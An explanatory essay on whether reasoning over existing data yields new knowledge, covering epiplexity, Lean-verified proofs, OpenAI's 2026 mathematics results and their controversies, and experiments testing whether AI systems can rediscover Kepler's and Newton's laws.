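Philosophers have had trouble explaining what anyone learns from a proof. In 1952 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed measuring the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out. "It is wet and windy" carries more information than "it is wet" because it also rules out calm, wet days. But if a conclusion follows from some premises, the premises already rule out everything the conclusion does. By this measure, Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem gave no new information to anyone who accepted the axioms. In 1973 Jaakko Hintikka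 called this puzzle the *scandal of deduction*, echoing C. D. Broad, who had called the unsolved problem of induction the scandal of philosophy. The data processing inequality has a similar consequence for records of the world, since processing a record cannot increase the information it contains about the world.

Hintikka's solution was to separate two kinds of information. Deduction never increases *depth information*, which takes account of every hidden contradiction, but it can increase *surface information*, which depends on the contradictions a reasoner has found so far. Suppose a village barber, himself a villager, shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves. This sounds possible until somebody asks whether he shaves himself. A proof adds surface information by exposing contradictions like this.

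Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected in 2009 that Hintikka's measure gives zero to every argument built only from "and", "or", "not" and "if", although some of these are hard. A puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque is a small example of this difficulty. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. But if she is, she is a married person looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is a married person looking at her. The answer is yes in both cases, so it follows from the facts given.

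D'Agostino and Floridi trace the difficulty to the two suppositions about Anne. The premises contain neither, so the reasoner has to introduce them and then discard them. They call such suppositions *virtual information* and grade arguments by how deeply the suppositions are nested. The number of cases to try can grow from two with one unknown to more than a billion with thirty.

### Information for a reader with limited computing power

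*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example of the same puzzle in computer science: AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess and the learning procedure fit into a short program, so by classical measures the finished system contains almost no information. Yet its network stores megabytes of numbers that encode things such as which openings work and how much each piece is worth in a given position.

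Finzi and colleagues think the paradox comes from assuming a reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader has no use for the finished network, because they could rerun the training instantly. For everybody else, having a description of AlphaZero's training is very different from having the network it produces after thousands of hours on specialised chips.

Their definition brings in a time limit. Suppose someone wants to store some data as compactly as possible, using a program that has to make its predictions within that limit. The total cost in bits is the length of the program plus the bits needed to record whatever it failed to predict. Let *P* be the program with the lowest total, and *P*(*x*) the probability it gives to the data *x*. Then

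epiplexity = length of *P*,

time-bounded entropy = average of log₂(1/*P*(*x*)).

*Epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity, is the amount of pattern that a reader with a given amount of computing power can extract from data. *Time-bounded entropy* is the information that still looks random to that reader. In a large collection of small pictures, Finzi and colleagues estimate that more than 99% of the information is random detail about exact pixels, much like most of the data in the three frames of the apple.

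Pseudorandom generators show that computation can create apparent randomness while adding almost no learnable structure. These programs stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. If a generator turned a 128-bit seed into a million bits, the output would contain only 128 bits of information for a reader with unlimited computing power. For a reader limited to efficient programs, it would contain nearly a million bits, almost all of them apparently random. Finzi and colleagues prove that the gain in apparent randomness is at least the difference in length, minus small corrections, while the epiplexity, which measures what the reader could learn rather than memorise, stays close to a constant. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

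Finzi and colleagues also ran an experiment with cellular automata, the rule-driven grids that Chaffin recognised in the message from Mars. They used a single row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depended only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. They filled rows at random, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first, using about 100 million tokens (the small units that such models read). The first row and the rule completely determine the last row, so by Shannon's measure the last row adds no information in any of the three cases they tried.

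The models' results differed greatly between rules:

| Rule | What a cell does at each step | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value | The models quickly predicted the last row, and there was little to learn |
| 30 | Takes its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1 | The models made no progress, and the last row looked random to them |
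| 54 | Flips if either neighbour is 1 | The models kept improving as computing power increased, and epiplexity was high |

Rule 15 is easy because 48 flips of each cell's value cancel out, leaving the first row shifted 48 places. Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide in regular ways, and a model can learn these patterns without following every cell.

The result for rule 30 depends heavily on the reader. A phone can apply the rule 48 times in a moment and get every cell right, but the models had to jump straight to the last row. In a second experiment, on rule 54, Finzi and colleagues trained models that could work through the rows in between. Above a certain amount of computing power, these models suddenly outperformed the ones that jumped ahead, probably because they had found the short rule. Epiplexity then dropped, since a short rule takes few bits to write down.

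A proof can teach people something even though its result already follows from the axioms, because they couldn't have extracted the result in the time they had. This is a reasonable answer to the "scandal of deduction", the puzzle of how deduction can be informative. It doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, which says that processing data can't add information about facts outside the computation. Self-play could teach AlphaZero which moves win because the rules of chess determine that, but no amount of it could have taught AlphaZero which openings were popular in Paris in 1850.

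### Why a proof is easier to check than to find

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287 by multiplying the two numbers on a blackboard. By one account, finding them had taken him "three years of Sundays". Anyone in the audience who could do long multiplication could check the answer, even if they could never have found it. Meno's worry that an inquirer would not recognise the answer hardly applies here.

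The same holds for proofs, because each step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. But modern proofs run to hundreds of pages and skip steps that specialists find obvious. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the resulting "trust bottleneck", in which no researcher can personally check every result they rely on. Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, reduces the problem. Its users rewrite a proof as code that spells out every step, and the computer rejects the code if any step fails. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean* that only a small core program needs to be trustworthy, and that people who doubt it can export a proof and check it with a different program.

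Lean doesn't check whether the code states the theorem its users had in mind. A mistranslated question can have a valid proof, so somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the original, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes. This is a far smaller job than checking the proof, since a statement may take up a page and its proof hundreds. Swanson's method needed a clinical trial for each candidate, and any reader's judgement let some false leads through. Someone searching for proofs with Lean can try a million bad ideas and discard them all with almost no risk of accepting a false proof.

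### The Navier–Stokes solution

In September 2026 OpenAI used this advantage on one of the best-known problems in mathematics, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations. These nineteenth-century equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they always have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or could "blow up", with the speed at some point growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

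OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its AI agents proved that blowup can happen. The company asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. In around 50 hours, about 100 of them first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and used its coding tool to pass the most useful ideas from group to group. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then it had exchanged 2.7 million messages and written roughly 130 billion tokens. Another model then took 17 hours to produce and check a version in Lean.

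In the agents' solution, a fluid at rest begins to swirl under a smooth outside force. The swirl spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, spinning faster as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. The hard part is keeping the force smooth, because several terms in the equations grow without limit and have to cancel almost exactly.

Besides the axioms, the agents relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already published, according to Quanta Magazine. Most researchers on the problem were simulating possible blowups by computer and then accounting for every numerical error. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa instead stacked infinitely many layers of flow, each well behaved by itself, so that the combination blew up. By 2023 he and Córdoba had done this for a version of the Euler equations. But adding up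 the layers made the outside force rough, and the prize problem required a smooth one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

A separate dispute concerns unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent most of a year on related problems with the help of several companies' models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. OpenAI says it began its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster's statement appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have seen the pair's work. OpenAI denies this, and points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result needs no outside force, but says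 it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

The dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve, but not whether the answer was available without new observations. Even if the agents had seen all of the pair's work, none of it involved measurement. The published strategy matters more for judging the argument. Specialists had been able to read it for about three years, and the agents completed it in under four days. This is good evidence that a capable system can finish work begun in the literature, but weaker evidence that a system could have thought of the layers without Martínez-Zoroa. The rumours may also have helped, because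 they persuaded OpenAI that the problems were worth attempting, even though they were wrong about what the pair had solved.

### Solutions already in print

Eleven months earlier, OpenAI had announced solutions to problems that had already been solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists hundreds of problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of these problems for the first time and made progress on another eleven. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. His site lists a problem as open if he doesn't personally know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

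The answers the model found were already in print but unknown to the people who wanted them, like the stated answers Patrick Wilson described. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had merely scraped answers off the internet, which is roughly true but undervalues the search. Terence Tao saw literature searches as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics, partly because different papers use different terms for the same thing.

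Experts also overlook such answers. Erdős conjectured that any finite set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference can be extended to a larger set with a particular regular structure. Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon found in 2025 that the set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} is a counterexample. While writing this up, they discovered that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, almost thirty years before Erdős first posed the problem. They were so surprised that they had ChatGPT write Lean proofs of both counterexamples.

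A model's reuse of published ideas is harder to spot than its reuse of a finished solution. In August 2026 OpenAI released a paper of nearly 250 pages with results from its model Astra, and said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The results still answered open questions, but a reader who trusted the announcement would have overestimated how much the model had done by itself.

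### Four thousand problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that solve or make progress on 372 problems, from geometry to computer science. These were about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its unreleased model. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), most of the results came from a single prompt, which told the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open". Each result took an average of about three hours of computing on OpenAI's most powerful public service.

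One of the results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had yet proved. It states that a certain function, closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero only on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Apart from these exceptions, all the zeros were known to lie in a strip around that line. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros in a region next to the strip's edge, but the region grew thinner further up the strip. The model ruled them out in a band of constant width. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist, said that a human would have won a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, for this result.

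The following day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated one argument, and that two other manuscripts depended on a construction from it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, some to repair proofs and some to correct statements. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the problems came with code that a computer could check at the time of the release. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that by late November the repository listed about 42% of main results as having Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, and a few to contain serious errors.

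Three withdrawals among 722 is a low rate, but people find errors only where they look, and many of the papers are hard to read. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague had tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. A reader like him could learn from Lean that a theorem was true and still not know why.

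Many mathematicians care more about why a statement is true than about whether it is, since methods from one proof often solve other problems. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields medallists signed an open letter, and more than 8,000 colleagues later joined them. They warned that treating open problems as tests for new models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. The argument about existing data concerns only answers, so this criticism does not refute it. But if nobody could understand a superintelligence's theorems, they would add less to human knowledge than their number suggests.

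OpenAI has also not published a list of the problems its model failed to solve. Such a list would show whether the successes cluster in fields where nearly complete methods had already been published, as with Navier–Stokes, or are spread evenly across fields.

### Learning from one's own proofs

A system that can check its own proofs can also learn from them. It generates attempts, trains on those that pass the checker, and tries again. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) studies when such a loop eventually finds everything there is to find in a field. It treats each possible discovery as an item that the system has some probability of producing on each attempt.

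If the number of true items is finite, the loop will provably find them all, given enough time, under four conditions. The system must never lose what it has found. Each undiscovered item's chances of appearing must add up to infinity over all future rounds. The checker must accept each true item with at least some minimum probability, and it must never accept a false one.

The second condition makes precise the objection that a system can return only what it has stored. If a system has no chance of producing an item, and training never changes that, it will never find the item. Language models give almost every string of text some tiny chance, so in practice it matters whether that chance is large enough to find the item with the available computing power.

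Training can also shrink those chances. Suppose each round of training halves the chance of finding an undiscovered theorem, because it reinforces the kind of result the system already has. If the chance is 1% in the first round, it is 0.5% in the next, and the chances in all rounds add up to no more than 2%. The system will then probably never find the theorem, although it could have done so at the start. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that this can happen, and that pulling the system back towards a fixed starting distribution in each round prevents it. An item's chance then never falls below a fixed fraction of its chance in the starting distribution.

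A checker that makes mistakes causes a different problem. Let *M* be the chance that an attempt is a new truth, *U* the chance that it is false, *r* the share of truths the checker accepts, and *d* the share of falsehoods it wrongly accepts. When repeats are rare, the false share of newly accepted items is about

*dU* / (*rM* + *dU*).

Suppose 90% of attempts are false, and the checker accepts every truth and one falsehood in a thousand. If 5% of attempts are new truths, fewer than 2% of the new items it accepts are false. Once the easy truths have run out and only one attempt in 10,000 is a new truth, 90% of the new items accepted by the same checker are false. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the *contamination trap*. Training on the false items then makes the system likelier to produce more of them. Lean avoids the trap because its rate of false acceptance is effectively zero, which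 a laboratory test or a simulation can't match. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts spread similarly on a small scale, from one unchecked paper into two that relied on it.

New discoveries also take more attempts as they accumulate. Suppose the chance of finding the *j*th most accessible item is proportional to 1/*j*^α, with α greater than 1. Then the expected number of attempts needed to make *D* discoveries grows in proportion to *D*^α, provided that a reasonable fraction of attempts remain valid. If α is 2, making ten times as many discoveries takes a hundred times as many attempts.

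These are theorems about a simplified model, and Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out new measurements and conceptual reframing. Omitting reframing matters in mathematics. The layered flows, for example, made a whole family of blowup results easier to reach at once, which a fixed list of items in order of difficulty doesn't represent.

### What the axioms leave open

The axioms don't settle every mathematical question. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and simple enough for a computer to list, leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute. The best-known example from mainstream mathematics is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel showed in 1940 that the standard axioms can't refute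 it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they can't prove it, so no amount of thought about those axioms will settle it. Mathematicians could add an axiom that settles it, but they would need a reason beyond the existing axioms to accept the new one.

Gregory Chaitin found a limit that affects the search for short explanations. As Finzi and colleagues state it, any such set of axioms has a number *L*, often no more than a few thousand, such that nobody can use the axioms to prove, for any particular string, that its shortest program is longer than *L* bits. Suppose the axioms did prove that some string's shortest program is longer than a million bits. A computer could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first such proof, and print the string it was about. That search program needs only the axioms, the rules of proof and the number one million, so it would be far shorter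 than a million bits. This is a contradiction, because the program would print a string that was proved to have no program that short.

Almost all long strings need long programs to produce them. If someone tosses a coin 10,000 times, the chance that a program shorter than 5,000 bits can produce the results is less than one in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰, but no proof will ever show that a particular set of results has no such program. For the same reason, a superintelligence that compressed the laws of physics to Hutter's 160,000 bits could look for something shorter, but it could never prove that nothing much shorter exists.

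Even when a proof exists, there is no general way to tell how long it will take to find. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. So no formula can give a maximum proof length based on the length of the statement, because a computer could then try every proof up to that length and decide whether one exists. A blind search can also fail to find shorter proofs. If each step offers 20 plausible moves, a 50-step proof is one of about 10⁶⁵ possible sequences. Finzi and colleagues found similar growth in a small experiment. They hid some of the 32 starting cells from a model and had it predict the row that rule 30 would produce four steps later. The computing power it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if it were trying every way of filling them in.

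*P versus NP*, another of the Millennium problems, is roughly the question of whether a better method could always avoid this kind of growth. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of a given length is an NP problem. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how fast a machine could do this, and noted that a fast enough method would let machines replace mathematicians' thinking on yes-or-no questions. If P equals NP and there is a practical method for solving NP problems, finding a proof would be hardly more difficult than checking one, and pseudorandom generators would not exist. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but no one has proved it.

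A proof that P and NP differ would not show that any particular problem is hard, because it would concern the worst cases, and the problems mathematicians care about may not be among them. The agents solved Navier–Stokes by using published work to choose which kinds of flow to try, rather than searching blindly. Of the roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model did not solve, some may only need more than three hours of computing, others may need an idea as new as Martínez-Zoroa's, and a few may be undecidable, like the continuum hypothesis. A failed search does not show which of these reasons applies.

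## Finding the laws of planetary motion in a table of positions

Lean can confirm that a proof follows from the axioms, but no program can confirm that a law of nature follows from observations, which only support a law and may fit several equally well. In the classic case of inferring laws from observations, Johannes Kepler, an assistant to Tycho Brahe, worked out how the planets move almost entirely from Tycho's records. Researchers have since tested whether machines can do something similar.

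### What Tycho recorded

Tycho observed with the naked eye from an island in Denmark. An entry in his log gives the time and a planet's direction, but not its distance. Gingerich (2011), in *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it*, puts Tycho's typical error at two arcminutes or less. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about thirty arcminutes wide. In Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, Tao says that these records were ten times as precise as any before them.

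Tycho wanted to know the distance to Mars because it would decide between two theories that predicted nearly the same directions. In Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, Mars never comes closer to us than the Sun does. In Copernicus's Sun-centred system, it comes to about half the Sun's distance. Tycho planned to sight Mars in the evening and again before dawn, from a different angle. Astronomers then believed that the Sun was twenty times nearer than it is. If they had been right, the direction of Mars would have shifted by up to about 12 arcminutes, which Tycho could have measured. The true shift is about half an arcminute, too small for him to detect.

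In 1587 Tycho Brahe thought he had found the shift in Mars's apparent position that Copernicus's system predicted, and he told several people in letters. The shift was an artefact of his correction for the way the atmosphere bends light, which used a table he had built on a false distance to the Sun. He stopped mentioning the result when he discovered the error. His sightings had not settled the distance to Mars, and his result came from his own assumption about the distance to the Sun.

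### Getting distances from directions

In August 1593 Mars was more than four degrees ahead of where the Copernican tables put it and more than five degrees behind where the Ptolemaic tables put it. Kepler, who joined Tycho's staff around 1600, traced these errors to the Earth's orbit. Copernicus had assumed that the Earth moved at a constant speed. Kepler thought that the Sun drove the planets around their orbits, so the Earth should move faster when it was closer to the Sun. To test this, he needed to know how the Earth's distance from the Sun changes during the year.

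Kepler worked out the Earth's orbit by comparing sightings of Mars made 687 days apart. Mars takes 687 days to go round the Sun, so it was back at the same point for the second sighting. The Earth takes about 730 days to complete two orbits, so it was still about 43 days short of its starting place. The two sightings therefore show Mars at one point from two different positions of the Earth. The University of Virginia's *More Kepler* compares this to finding a ship's position from two lighthouses, with the Sun and Mars as the lighthouses.

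On any date the Sun, the Earth and Mars form a triangle. Tycho's log gives the angle at the Earth, between the Sun and Mars. The angle at the Sun depends on the directions of the other two as seen from there. The Earth's direction is simply the opposite of the Sun's direction as we see it. Kepler could get the direction of Mars from a night when Mars stood exactly opposite the Sun, since the Earth then lies on the line between them. Suppose the angle at the Earth is 120° and the angle at the Sun is 25°. The angle at Mars must be 35°, and the Earth's distance from the Sun is

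sin 35° / sin 120° = 0.66

of the distance from the Sun to Mars. A sighting 687 days later gives the Earth's distance at another point in its orbit as a fraction of the same length, because Mars has returned to the same place. With several such sightings Kepler could map the Earth's orbit. He found that its centre was only half as far from the Sun as Copernicus had thought, and this removed most of the error of 1593.

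Kepler then used the method in reverse. Once he knew where the Earth was on each date, two lines of sight taken 687 days apart crossed at Mars, and each new pair of sightings gave him another point on its path. The angles give only the ratios between these distances, so they determine the shape of the solar system but not its size in miles.

### From a circle to an ellipse

The best circular orbit Kepler could find for Mars was wrong by up to eight arcminutes as seen from the Sun. He wrote that he did not dare stop there, because Tycho's observations were too accurate. The true orbit is less than half a per cent narrower than it is long. If the records had been ten times less accurate, he would have had little reason to give up the circle.

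We can measure Kepler's gain in bits. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes the progress from Tycho to Kepler to Newton as compression, in which a few numbers that define an orbit replace a thick book of positions. The total also includes a list of the theory's errors, as in Finzi and colleagues' measure. If the circle's errors were typically twice as large as the ellipse's, listing them would take about one more bit per sighting, or 1,000 more bits for a thousand sightings. Specifying an ellipse instead of a circle takes far fewer extra bits than that.

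This argument rules out a circle but doesn't show that the orbit is an ellipse. Gingerich reports that Kepler tried various ovals that could have fitted the observations equally well. Kepler's correspondent David Fabricius wrote that he could match them with a set of circles. Kepler chose the ellipse because the Sun lay at one of its two foci, the points that define its shape, which made it easier to imagine how the Sun might push a planet along it. His explanation of the push was wrong, since he had no concept of inertia, but his preference for a physical cause led him to the right curve. Newton later remarked that Kepler knew the orbit was oval and "guest it to be elliptical".

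Many of Kepler's other guesses failed. Tao describes an early one, that the five regular solids, such as the cube, fit between the spheres of the six known planets. It was out by about 10%. Kepler's third law, that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun, was based on only those six planets. So was a formula for the planets' distances that Johann Bode later promoted. It predicted a planet between Mars and Jupiter, where astronomers found the asteroid Ceres, and it also fitted Uranus. But it puts Neptune nearly 39 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the actual figure is about 30. Tao thinks that Kepler was lucky, and that six points were too few to be reliable.

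Kepler's success still supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because he found the ellipse by analysing existing records. A better reasoner might have found it much sooner.

### A disguised solar system

In 2026 Pavel Panchekha, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, gave an AI system a version of Kepler's problem. Every large language model has been trained on text about Kepler's laws, so he had to keep the system from recognising the subject. *Can LLMs accelerate science?* describes how he simulated two planets orbiting a star for 30 years, with orbits similar but not identical to those of the Earth and Mars. He recorded where an observer on the inner planet would see the sun, the outer planet and a star like Polaris. This produced about 15,000 sightings, with no gaps for cloudy nights. The angles were given to a thousandth of a degree, about thirty times finer than Tycho's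 typical error.

He removed the labels and gave the file to ChatGPT Pro, a slower and more powerful version of OpenAI's chatbot. He told it that the numbers came from three probes in some kind of "nanocircuit" experiment, and that the underlying pattern was "extremely simple, almost geometrical".

The system immediately guessed that the numbers were angles and radii, but both were angles on the sky. It tried circles with different centres. It spent a long time on whether the first column was time before concluding that it was. Then it looked for repeating cycles and found that the third probe, the disguised Mars, repeated about every 2.1 time units (years).

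Panchekha takes the interval the system found, about 2.1 years, to be the length of the planet's year, and so thinks the system was very close to Kepler's key step. The interval is more likely to be the time between the dates when the two planets line up with the sun. For the real Mars that time is also about 2.1 years, while the Martian year is 1.88. The planet's year can be calculated from the interval. In one year the inner planet completes one orbit and gains 0.47 of an orbit on the outer one, so the outer one completes 0.53 of an orbit and needs about 1.9 years for a whole one. But a solver would only do this calculation after guessing that the observer was moving too.

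The system then added more and more cycles, much as Ptolemy's followers had added circles. It found that adding the points of one circle to the points of another gave roughly the right pattern. Panchekha reads this as a sun-centred arrangement and calls the insight "Copernican, but not Keplerian". This may be generous, because Ptolemy's system also adds two circles to get the direction of Mars, and the sum doesn't show which body is at the centre. After 67 minutes the system had missed the ellipses. It described the data as a rotating ray with a "breathing" orbit and barely described the third probe.

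Panchekha then told it that his friend said the answer was two ellipses added together and seen on a sphere, and asked it to check. After another 41 minutes, it judged the friend's claim well supported and ranked it above its own answer. It still couldn't work out how to convert the positions into the recorded angles, so it never reproduced the data.

The system could not find the answer but appeared to recognize it when told, which would answer the recognition objection in Meno's puzzle. The evidence of recognition is weak, though, because someone with access to the answer had just told the system that it was wrong and what the answer was, and chatbots often defer to such corrections. A fair test would also offer false answers, to see whether the system rejected them. Good recognition was certainly possible, since two ellipses with the right conversion would reproduce all 15,000 sightings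 almost to the last digit.

The failure to find the ellipses is also hard to interpret. Panchekha ran the test once, on one system, and suspects that he made it too hard by hiding that the angles were positions on a sphere. The story about a circuit also pointed the system away from the right kind of explanation. Kepler had poorer data, but he knew that he was looking at the sky from a globe, which light was the Sun, and how long Mars takes to orbit it. Panchekha argues that such context didn't matter much, but the step with the 687 days depends on it. A newer model might well do better, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test.

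### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Yudkowsky and Soares left open whether a system trained to predict Tycho's journal would find the law or only a collection of rules of thumb. Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had not been trained on.

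They then tested whether the model had learned anything like gravity by giving it a small amount of further training to predict the force on the planet. Its predictions were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for short formulas to find the law its answers implied. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none of them was Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of one of the masses, and not on distance at all. When they repeated the exercise with a model that received the true masses and positions, the program recovered Newton's law every time, so the method could find it.

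Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together, which it never did well. Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary coordinates instead, and added small random errors during training so it would learn to recover from its own mistakes. Then they varied how many past positions it could see.

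With 100 past positions, the network fitted an ellipse and continued along it. Its internal activity gave the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly, but the force only roughly. With two past positions, the activity gave the force almost exactly and the dimensions only roughly. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is going, which is enough to calculate the next position with Newton's law. The network that saw 100 positions made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points averages out small errors. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured Kepler's description over Newton's.

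Liu and colleagues describe their three assumptions as simple and general. The first two are, but the people who chose to show the network exactly two positions already knew Newton's law. They also had to know what a force was before they could look for one inside the network.

### What earlier programs had built in

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered the law of gravity from 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their network predicted each body's acceleration by adding up the forces from all the other bodies. They built in two of Newton's laws of motion, that acceleration is force divided by mass and that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. They also rotated the data at random so that no direction in space was special.

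The system still had to learn from the data how the force depends on mass and distance. A search through more than a hundred million formulas selected Newton's. That formula predicted later positions better than the network it was extracted from. The system also estimated the masses, which it had not been given, with an average error of about 1.6% once it had the formula.

The positions came from NASA's Horizons service, which calculates them with a model of gravity fitted to observations. The result shows that the method can recover a law from clean and detailed records, but not that it could have done so from Tycho's log. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) has a similar weakness. It reports that AI Feynman, a formula-finding program by Udrescu and Tegmark, obtained the ellipse of Mars from the Rudolphine Tables, which Kepler had calculated from his own elliptical orbits. The researchers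 also had to transform the angles and limit the kinds of formula the program could try.

Some of the masses were poorly determined even in Lemos and colleagues' data. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so its orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass, which has to be estimated from its pull on other bodies. Venus and Mercury have no moons, and their mass estimates were among the worst. Tracking a spacecraft as it flew past either planet would improve the estimate, while a longer table of the planet's own positions would hardly help.

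### One table, several laws

Data can underdetermine a theory to different degrees, and planetary orbits provide examples of most of them. The simulated planets in Vafa and colleagues' study did not attract one another, so Kepler's laws and Newton's law would predict exactly the same positions for them forever. Fit alone could not favour either, however many orbits were recorded. A network that learned only Kepler's laws would have predicted the positions as well as one that learned Newton's law.

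Records that cover more kinds of thing can distinguish Newton's law from Kepler's laws. Planets disturb one another's orbits slightly, which Newton's law predicts and Kepler's laws don't. Newton's law also covers the Moon, comets, tides and falling objects. Someone with records of all these has strong reason to prefer it, because one short law replaces many separate rules. Einstein's theory agrees with Newton's almost everywhere in the solar system, but by 1900 astronomers' records included a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit that Newton's law did not explain.

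For a time, the theory that fits the data better can even be further from the truth. Tao notes that Copernicus's theory was simpler than Ptolemy's but less accurate, because Ptolemy's successors had spent over a thousand years adjusting theirs. A machine that ranked theories by accuracy in 1543 would have put the Earth at the centre. One that gave enough weight to simplicity might have chosen Copernicus's theory, but its predictions would have been worse until Kepler introduced elliptical orbits.

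All these choices relied on a prior, and the successful ones relied on a good one. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a program fitted to some of Tycho's sightings of Mars. The program works, but it has Kepler's assumptions built in, including that the planets follow simple paths round the Sun. This supports the objection that no conclusion can be drawn from data without a prior, but it doesn't show that a machine must already know the answer to have a good prior, since Kepler didn't know it either.

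### Invented physics

A disguise like Panchekha's keeps a model from recalling the answer, but it also hides things that any astronomer would know. Another way to prevent recall is to invent a world whose laws no textbook contains. Zhang (2026) tested three models on such worlds in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. Each model received ten or twelve observations in everyday language and had to infer the rules, restate them precisely, predict new cases and review its own work. Each step ran in a fresh session containing only the model's earlier answers. To pass, a model had to get the first three steps right, and in the first two worlds its rules also had to be concise and well organised.

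| World | Rule | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed force law | A push sets a body's speed, not its acceleration | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Aristotle's physics | Heavier things fall faster, and smoke naturally rises | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Decay World | Whatever one measures shrinks by 1% a second | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

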